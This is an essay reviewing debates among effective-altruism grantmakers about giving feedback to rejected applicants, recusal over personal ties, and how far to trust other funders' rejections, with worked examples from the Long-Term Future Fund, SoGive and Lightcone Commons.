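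*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests that a funder score every application on the usual reasons for success and failure, then publish the totals, as a middle option between private notes and public reports. Applicants would at least learn which faults were common, and donors would learn something about the fund.

### A funder that answered everyone

SoGive, a research organisation that advises donors, ran a small grants programme in 2022, partly because applicants got little feedback elsewhere. When the programme launched, SoGive expected to give more detailed feedback to only some applicants. It ended up giving feedback to all 26 and funded six of them.

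The staff first skimmed each application and scored it from 0 to 3. They then held video calls with 18 applicants and scored them on criteria such as how important the problem was and how likely the applicant was to deliver. Seven had a second call. The skim was informative, since no application that averaged below 1.5 won a grant. They learned a good deal more from the first call, but the second changed little, and further research generally didn't shift their impressions much. This somewhat supports Zhang's view that longer study rarely changes a decision, though the sample is tiny and the staff whose opinions stayed the same also made the decisions.

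Many of the faults SoGive found in applications could be fixed. Applicants described promising research without explaining how it would change anyone's behaviour, left out deadlines and staff hours, or ignored the ways a project might backfire. SoGive had copied its application form from EA Funds, and ended up asking about the route to impact and possible harms in every call. It concluded that the form should have included these questions from the start. Applicants would then know what matters before they are rejected.

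In other cases the idea was promising but the leader lacked the time, skills or contacts. SoGive advised these leaders to consider bringing in others and taking a different role themselves. It also helped some applicants improve their plans enough to win funding. One agreed to do his research inside an existing institute instead of founding a new organisation, and another project cut its costs. These cases don't show that advice can produce the exceptional grants Zhang cared most about.

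SoGive described the difficulty of giving feedback as mainly emotional. It was hard to be honest without causing offence in a small community, and applicants might expect the conversation to continue. Isobel, who ran the programme, sent fairly honest comments and then made it a rule not to answer replies. This reduced the pressure on her but prevented the two-way exchange that Reinstein wanted.

A larger fund would struggle to copy this. In a year, the Long-Term Future Fund had about thirty times as many unsuccessful applicants as SoGive, whose staff had already interviewed most of theirs. SoGive planned a lighter process if it ran the programme again, but still recommended that other funders give good feedback.

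### After 2022

In August 2023 a reader asked whether unsuccessful applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund received even a short summary of the reasons. Zhang answered that most did not. Zhang had once written fairly detailed comments for an applicant but was talked out of sending them, probably for good reasons. The fund's team would have loved to give more feedback with about three times the staff, but until then they ranked it below answering applicants faster, having more people look at each grant, public communication, fundraising and several other tasks.

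The next month Zhang said that the fund did a "pretty shitty job" for applicants, citing slow replies and scarce feedback. Asked what they would tell discouraged newcomers, Zhang warned them against overrating a grantmaker's opinion. Zhang said the fund would keep making mistakes, and people who still believed in their projects could continue in their own time or look for money elsewhere. This is kind advice to someone who narrowly missed out, but it could be bad advice to someone whose project the fund thought harmful. Applicants who aren't given a reason can't tell which group they are in.

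*Grantmakers should give more feedback* argued that the silence also damages the movement. EA culture encourages people to apply when in doubt. The post's author, who had sought better feedback from the EA Infrastructure Fund, thought this combined badly with unexplained rejections and unpublished success rates, leaving people feeling disrespected, including some who lead the movement's national groups. One commenter objected that the post never weighed the benefits of feedback against its drawbacks, and another that compulsory feedback would worsen the shortage of evaluators. The post draws only on its author's experience and conversations, so it cannot show how many people leave for this reason.

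In *Hamp's shortform*, Hamp expressed frustration at getting a generic rejection from EA Funds after almost a year of voluntary community work. The same email asked Hamp to take a minute to give EA Funds feedback on the application process.

Refusing people is hard on grantmakers too. Ozden wrote in 2026 that he did not enjoy repeatedly saying no to passionate, hardworking people, some of them friends. He had heard of open funds that reject 90–95% of applicants, though he rejected a smaller share. People often introduced him to groups that needed money. He would have liked to call each group to explain why it was a poor fit, but he rarely had time.

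The Transformative AI Fund plans to explain its decisions mainly through public quarterly reports. EA Funds says these will break down grants by cause and size and include representative accounts of what the fund supported and why. This brings back the kind of feedback Zhang preferred in 2022. EA Funds did not promise to send individual reasons to the applicants it turns down.

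## How should funders treat personal ties to applicants and rejections by other funders?

In small fields like forecasting and AI safety, the grantmaker who knows most about a project is often a friend or former colleague of the person running it. Zhang concluded that grantmakers in EA cannot avoid conflicts of interest if they want to do the most good. Recusal means staying out of the discussion of a grant, the vote on it, or both. If the managers with the most ties always recuse themselves, the fund makes worse decisions because it can't draw on what they know, and the other managers spend time trying to learn it themselves.

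Zhang started by recusing themselves over even small ties. By May 2022 they mostly followed what they took to be the usual practice:

- definite recusal for romantic relationships
- very likely recusal for employment or housing relationships
- probable recusal for close friends
- disclosure for other relationships, without recusal by default.

They also made a conscious effort not to become too friendly with the people they funded.

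### How strict should recusal be?

A commenter, ofer, compared this practice with a draft policy that Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, had published in January 2022. The draft covered any relationship that could significantly bias a manager's judgement or appear to, including close friendships and close working relationships. By default, a manager with such a relationship would stay out of the discussion and the vote. If nobody else could evaluate the application, EA Funds would try to pass it to another good funder. If that was difficult, EA Funds preferred to have the conflicted manager evaluate the application rather than leave it unevaluated, but only after the chair and the head of EA Funds had discussed the case carefully.

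Parikh, who had recently replaced Vollmer, thought Zhang's practice was consistent with the policy. When managers were unsure about a tie, he and the chairs often told them to proceed as usual, or to join the discussion without voting. That advice is looser than the draft's default. A manager who doesn't vote can still influence the result, because colleagues who know little about a project will rely on whoever knows most.

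Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, posted a first draft of a conflict-of-interest policy for the fund and asked readers whether the whole approach was a good idea. In May 2022, Parikh still intended to publish a polished policy but didn't know when he would have time.

ofer wanted a stricter rule for projects concerned with existential risks that people create, such as those from AI. If such a project would not get funding without the vote of the applicant's close friend, the fund should not support it. As an invented example, suppose two managers score an application 1.5 and 2.0, and the applicant's friend scores it 5. The average is 2.8, which is enough if the threshold is 2.5. Without the friend's score the average is 1.75, so under ofer's rule the application fails.

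The friend may be right and know something important that the others don't. But ofer argued that it is often very hard to tell whether a project of this kind will do good or harm, so bias and self-deception can easily determine the answer. ofer also thought that a detailed policy, probably a public one, should settle these cases so that grantmakers don't have to judge their own conflicts of interest.

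For projects that might backfire, ofer's rule seems better than Zhang's "probable recusal". The friend can still point colleagues to published work or suggest independent referees, so the fund keeps much of the friend's knowledge without counting the friend's vote. The rule takes other people's time, which Zhang was trying to save, so it makes less sense for a small grant that could only waste a little money. It would also have mattered more as the fund got busier, because once a single manager was evaluating most applications, one friendly opinion could almost decide the outcome by itself.

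Another commenter, aogara, had been surprised by how often grantmakers and recipients were close, and mentioned the AI company Anthropic. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who was then influential in longtermist funding. ofer replied that Anthropic's money came from investors rather than grantmakers, but agreed that the marriage could create conflicts of interest in Karnofsky's grant decisions. Karnofsky had said publicly that he was about as conflicted over Anthropic as he could be.

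When aogara asked how much such ties distorted the movement's beliefs, Zhang guessed that the effect was pretty small compared with other sources of distortion, but had no good way to check this against similar communities because it was hard to say which communities were similar. A funder could compare the results of grants to managers' friends with those of grants to strangers, though this would take many grants and a fair way to judge the results.

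Zhang's practice may have become a little stricter. In their 2022 list, Zhang called only for disclosing minor ties. In September 2023, while discussing organisations that try to help non-humans in the long-term future, Zhang mentioned a small conflict of interest with one and said they would likely recuse themselves if it applied for funding.

### Why gratitude is a mistake

Zhang thought recipients were wrong to feel grateful to the person who approved their grant. The money wasn't the grantmaker's, and Zhang didn't want a culture of patronage and favours. They also saw themselves as a steward of the money they donated personally, which they said "belongs to the world".

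Readers asked what they should do instead of thanking grantmakers, since saying thank you is ordinary politeness. Zhang did not object to one polite thank-you, but was thinking of an event where about seven employees of an organisation Zhang had recommended for a grant each thanked Zhang. Zhang suggested that recipients ask themselves whether they would also thank a grantmaker for evaluating projects unrelated to their own. Recipients could thank the funding organisation or, as another reader proposed, say they were honoured by the trust and would try to live up to it.

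The worry is reasonable, because a grantmaker who gets used to warm thanks may find it harder to refuse the same people next year. But Zhang's remedy addresses only what recipients say. They still depend on the grantmaker's good opinion for their next grant, so they have reason to be friendly whether or not they feel grateful.

### The fund's last grants

The same problem arose when the fund closed in August 2026. The managers sent part of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had started while he was a manager of the fund. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the fund to provide about $2 million of a first round of $15 million to $25 million. He listed himself and Parikh among the evaluators, who recommend grants for the platform's funders to make.

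The platform normally charges funders 3%, plus 2% for the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh said that Lightcone would waive both fees on the fund's contribution, to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. On $2 million, the waiver is worth about $100,000.

A reader welcomed the waiver but thought bias in who received the grants mattered more. In such a small field, the reader argued, many recipients would surely be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

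The reader was right that the larger conflict lies in which projects Habryka and Parikh favour. Waiving the evaluator's fee stops Habryka's organisation from profiting from a decision he helped make, but it doesn't affect which projects they favour. The fee would have given no reason to favour friends anyway, since it is the same 2% whichever project gets the money.

Parikh had a good reason to keep the same people involved. Donors had given to the fund because they trusted its managers. Lightcone Commons also makes their choices easier to check, because by default all funders and evaluators on the platform can see the order in which each evaluator would fund projects. This is closer to Zhang's disclosure than to recusal, and it helps only if someone on the platform knows about the friendships and is willing to raise them.

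### Why a project might still need money

Grantmakers also have to decide how to treat applicants whom other funders have rejected. Zhang expected the best projects to find money elsewhere if one funder missed them, but approving them still saves valuable people time. Zhang therefore thought it more accurate to credit a grantmaker with the full value of a grant than to credit them only with projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

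If good projects usually find money, adverse selection should be strong among projects still looking for it. Zhang took up this awkward consequence fifteen months later.

Zhang's August 2023 post warned new grantmakers, and rich donors who were starting to make their own decisions, about projects that were fairly well known in EA but still had no money. There was a decent chance that an existing funder had already turned such a project down, sometimes for reasons the funder couldn't make public. Zhang was still glad to have the newcomers, because more funders could bring different views and contacts, hold each other to account and compete to answer faster.

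Zhang gave nine anonymised examples, changing some details and combining some cases. In one, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang investigated and found enough concerns about the person's character or integrity to decide against funding. By this Zhang meant evidence of things like plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts. In another, a different funder told Zhang about serious doubts over a project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous. In a third, the applicant had received a research grant from the fund before, produced no results and never explained why.

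Several donors also told one of the managers that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would, and they could pay faster. The manager checked and found that the fund had already rejected several of these projects.

The applicant whose minor warning signs led to no problems is the most useful example for judging Zhang's argument. The funder that supported the project had apparently not made the same checks, and Zhang took the case as evidence that too much caution can be a serious mistake. Zhang chose the examples partly because they involved possible harm, so they don't show how often another funder's rejection signals a serious problem.

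Publicly explaining rejections would help other funders but discourage applicants, and it might reveal information the fund received in confidence. It could also start a cascade, in which each funder refuses a project because the last one did. New funders often don't think to ask privately about earlier rejections, and applicants don't always mention them. A new funder therefore can't easily tell whether others never saw the project or refused it for reasons that were good, bad, or irrelevant to the new funder.

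### What a refusal tells the next funder

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 projects are good. An earlier funder evaluates them all and rejects 40% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, so the 75 rejected projects include 12 good ones and 63 bad ones. A rejected project then has a 16% chance of being good, compared with 30% before the evaluation.

If the next funder is equally skilled and makes independent mistakes, it would approve about seven of the 12 good projects and six of the 63 bad ones. Only about 53% of its grants would be good, compared with 72% if it had been the first to see all 100 projects. It would therefore be overconfident if it ignored the earlier refusals, but if it copied them, the 12 good projects would go unfunded.

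If the earlier funder ran out of money before examining a project, the refusal isn't evidence about the project, and the chance stays at 30%. If the funder examined the project and wanted to support it but couldn't afford to, the chance is 72%. An applicant might describe all of these outcomes as "they didn't fund us", so it's well worth asking what happened.

One reader, Niki Kotsenko, asked what fraction of rejections came from a bad proposer, a bad proposal, a poor match with the funder or a lack of money. Nobody in the discussion answered. There is some evidence that many rejections have little to do with quality. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down many great ideas because it had too little money, could not evaluate them deeply enough or had complicated conflicts of interest. If a grantmaker stays out of a decision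 because they know the applicant well, the next funder may mistake the resulting rejection for a judgement on the project.

In September 2023 the fund itself had promising applications that it couldn't afford. A reader, Mckiev, asked it to publish them with its scores so that donors could support them directly. Parikh asked whether anonymous descriptions would be enough, but Mckiev wanted to see the real projects, because the fund's endorsement would be a strong signal to other donors. With the invented numbers above, an endorsement would raise the chance that a project was good from 30% to 72%.

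Bergal also warned against reading much into Open Philanthropy not having funded a project. She estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and said its grantmakers were extremely short of time. Habryka expected that if most of the fund's recipients applied there, many would wait months for an answer or be told to try a funder like his.

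These replies weaken the case for suspicion, but they also weaken Zhang's 2022 claim that another funder would probably support the best projects if the fund rejected them. If few strong applicants go to the largest funder, and that funder has little time for those who do, a mistaken rejection by the fund could end a project. Zhang's claim was more plausible in May 2022, when money was plentiful. In their 2023 post, Zhang called it risky to assume that every project is adversely selected, because EA funding is far from efficient.

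### Is it worth funding many failures?

Austin, who worked on the funding platform Manifund, learned from Zhang's examples but doubted that he should spend much effort avoiding bad grants. He compared longtermist grants to seed investments in new companies. Investors can still do well after 99 failures if the hundredth company becomes the next Facebook, so they should worry more about missing that company. His own earlier project, the forecasting site Manifold, looked sketchy when it first sought money, and two programmes turned it down before ACX Grants supported it.

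Jeff Kaufman objected that a seed investor can lose only the money invested, while a longtermist grant can do much more damage. It might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support someone with poor judgement about publishing dangerous information.

Austin replied with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about nothing, so funding everything gains 600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything loses 1,000 and careful selection matters a lot. He thought the real world was more like the first set, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and the best ones often don't look impressive at the start.

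The figures clarify the disagreement but don't settle it, because nobody knows which set is more realistic. Even the favourable set depends on money being plentiful. If the money for each project could have done six units of good elsewhere, funding 100 projects forgoes 600 units, which cancels the whole gain unless Austin had already subtracted them. By August 2023 the fund was short of money, so a failed grant meant giving up more good elsewhere than it would have a year earlier.

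The reason for the rejection matters too. An earlier funder that found a project unimpressive may have missed another Manifold, so a new funder can reasonably take a chance on it. But the new funder should want to know if the earlier one found evidence of faked data.

### Private warnings and rumours

Scott Alexander, the writer who decided to fund Manifold, asked why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for asking each other about applicants. Zhang said they were working on something like it. Parikh added that the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had shared information semi-systematically for about a year. He said data protection and the sensitivity of the information made this hard for most applications.

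A reader called Yellow thought a private channel would make some of the problems worse. Yellow found it odd to share a criticism among the people who control the money if it is too subjective or too unkind to publish. Yellow thought funders should publicly call out plagiarism or faked data but form their own opinions on most other matters, and that someone who fails to deliver on one small grant should usually get to try again elsewhere.

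Zhang agreed with part of this and listed what funders should and should not tell each other. They should not share that a proposal fell below their bar, that someone's public work was poor if the other funder can judge it, or anything they learned in confidence, such as that a family tragedy had interrupted a project. They should share their opinion of work that others can't see, concerns about character, and whether they have funded the applicant before, unless they promised not to. If the source of the information hasn't agreed to let it go further, the funder should share only its own conclusion.

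The main disagreement was over sharing expert opinions. Yellow thought it would be bad if an acquaintance's view of an applicant spread from funder to funder. Zhang wanted to share what experts said about whether work was new or respected in its field, because other grantmakers might lack the time or knowledge to find out. Sharing these opinions would catch applicants who exaggerate, but someone could then lose several grants because one expert was mistaken. Passing on the expert's reasons as well as the verdict would be safer, because the next funder could check them.

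Another reader, weeatquince, was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. This is a serious objection when applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, because they can't correct a false rumour they don't know about. Austin suggested a channel where only grantmakers could write but anyone could read. That would suit ordinary opinions about projects, but not information given in confidence.

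Checking with other funders also takes time. Austin thought it worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but for small ones each extra step delays the money, which has to wait for the slowest person to reply. Manifund had consulted other funders on two of its roughly 20 grants.

### Asking other funders

Stein-Perlman's 2026 advice calls adverse selection extremely important and compares it to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. A grant makes the most difference when nobody else would fund the project, but other funders may be unwilling because they know of a problem with it. Asking them often solves this, though some of their reasons may be secret or take too long to explain.

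Stein-Perlman also warns that a funder can go too far in trying to make a difference with its money. Paying only for projects that everyone else has refused is generally uncooperative, because it leaves other funders to pay for everything they are willing to support.

*Lightcone Commons* deals with this by having funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000, so neither gains much by waiting for the other.

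The platform also makes it easier to find out what others think. With applicants' permission, it imported live applications from the fund. Funders can read all applications and almost all evaluations before committing any money, and evaluators can limit who sees their more sensitive comments. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the only restriction on joining is that participants must be trusted to keep necessary information confidential. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, worried that the role might damage his and other evaluators' judgement, though this had not happened when he did similar work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

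Applicants who agree to share an application don't get to see what funders write about it. Even the widest setting for sharing an evaluation on Habryka's platform excludes applicants, so weeatquince's objection still applies. A participating funder who thinks a project is harmful can warn the others but can't stop them from funding it.
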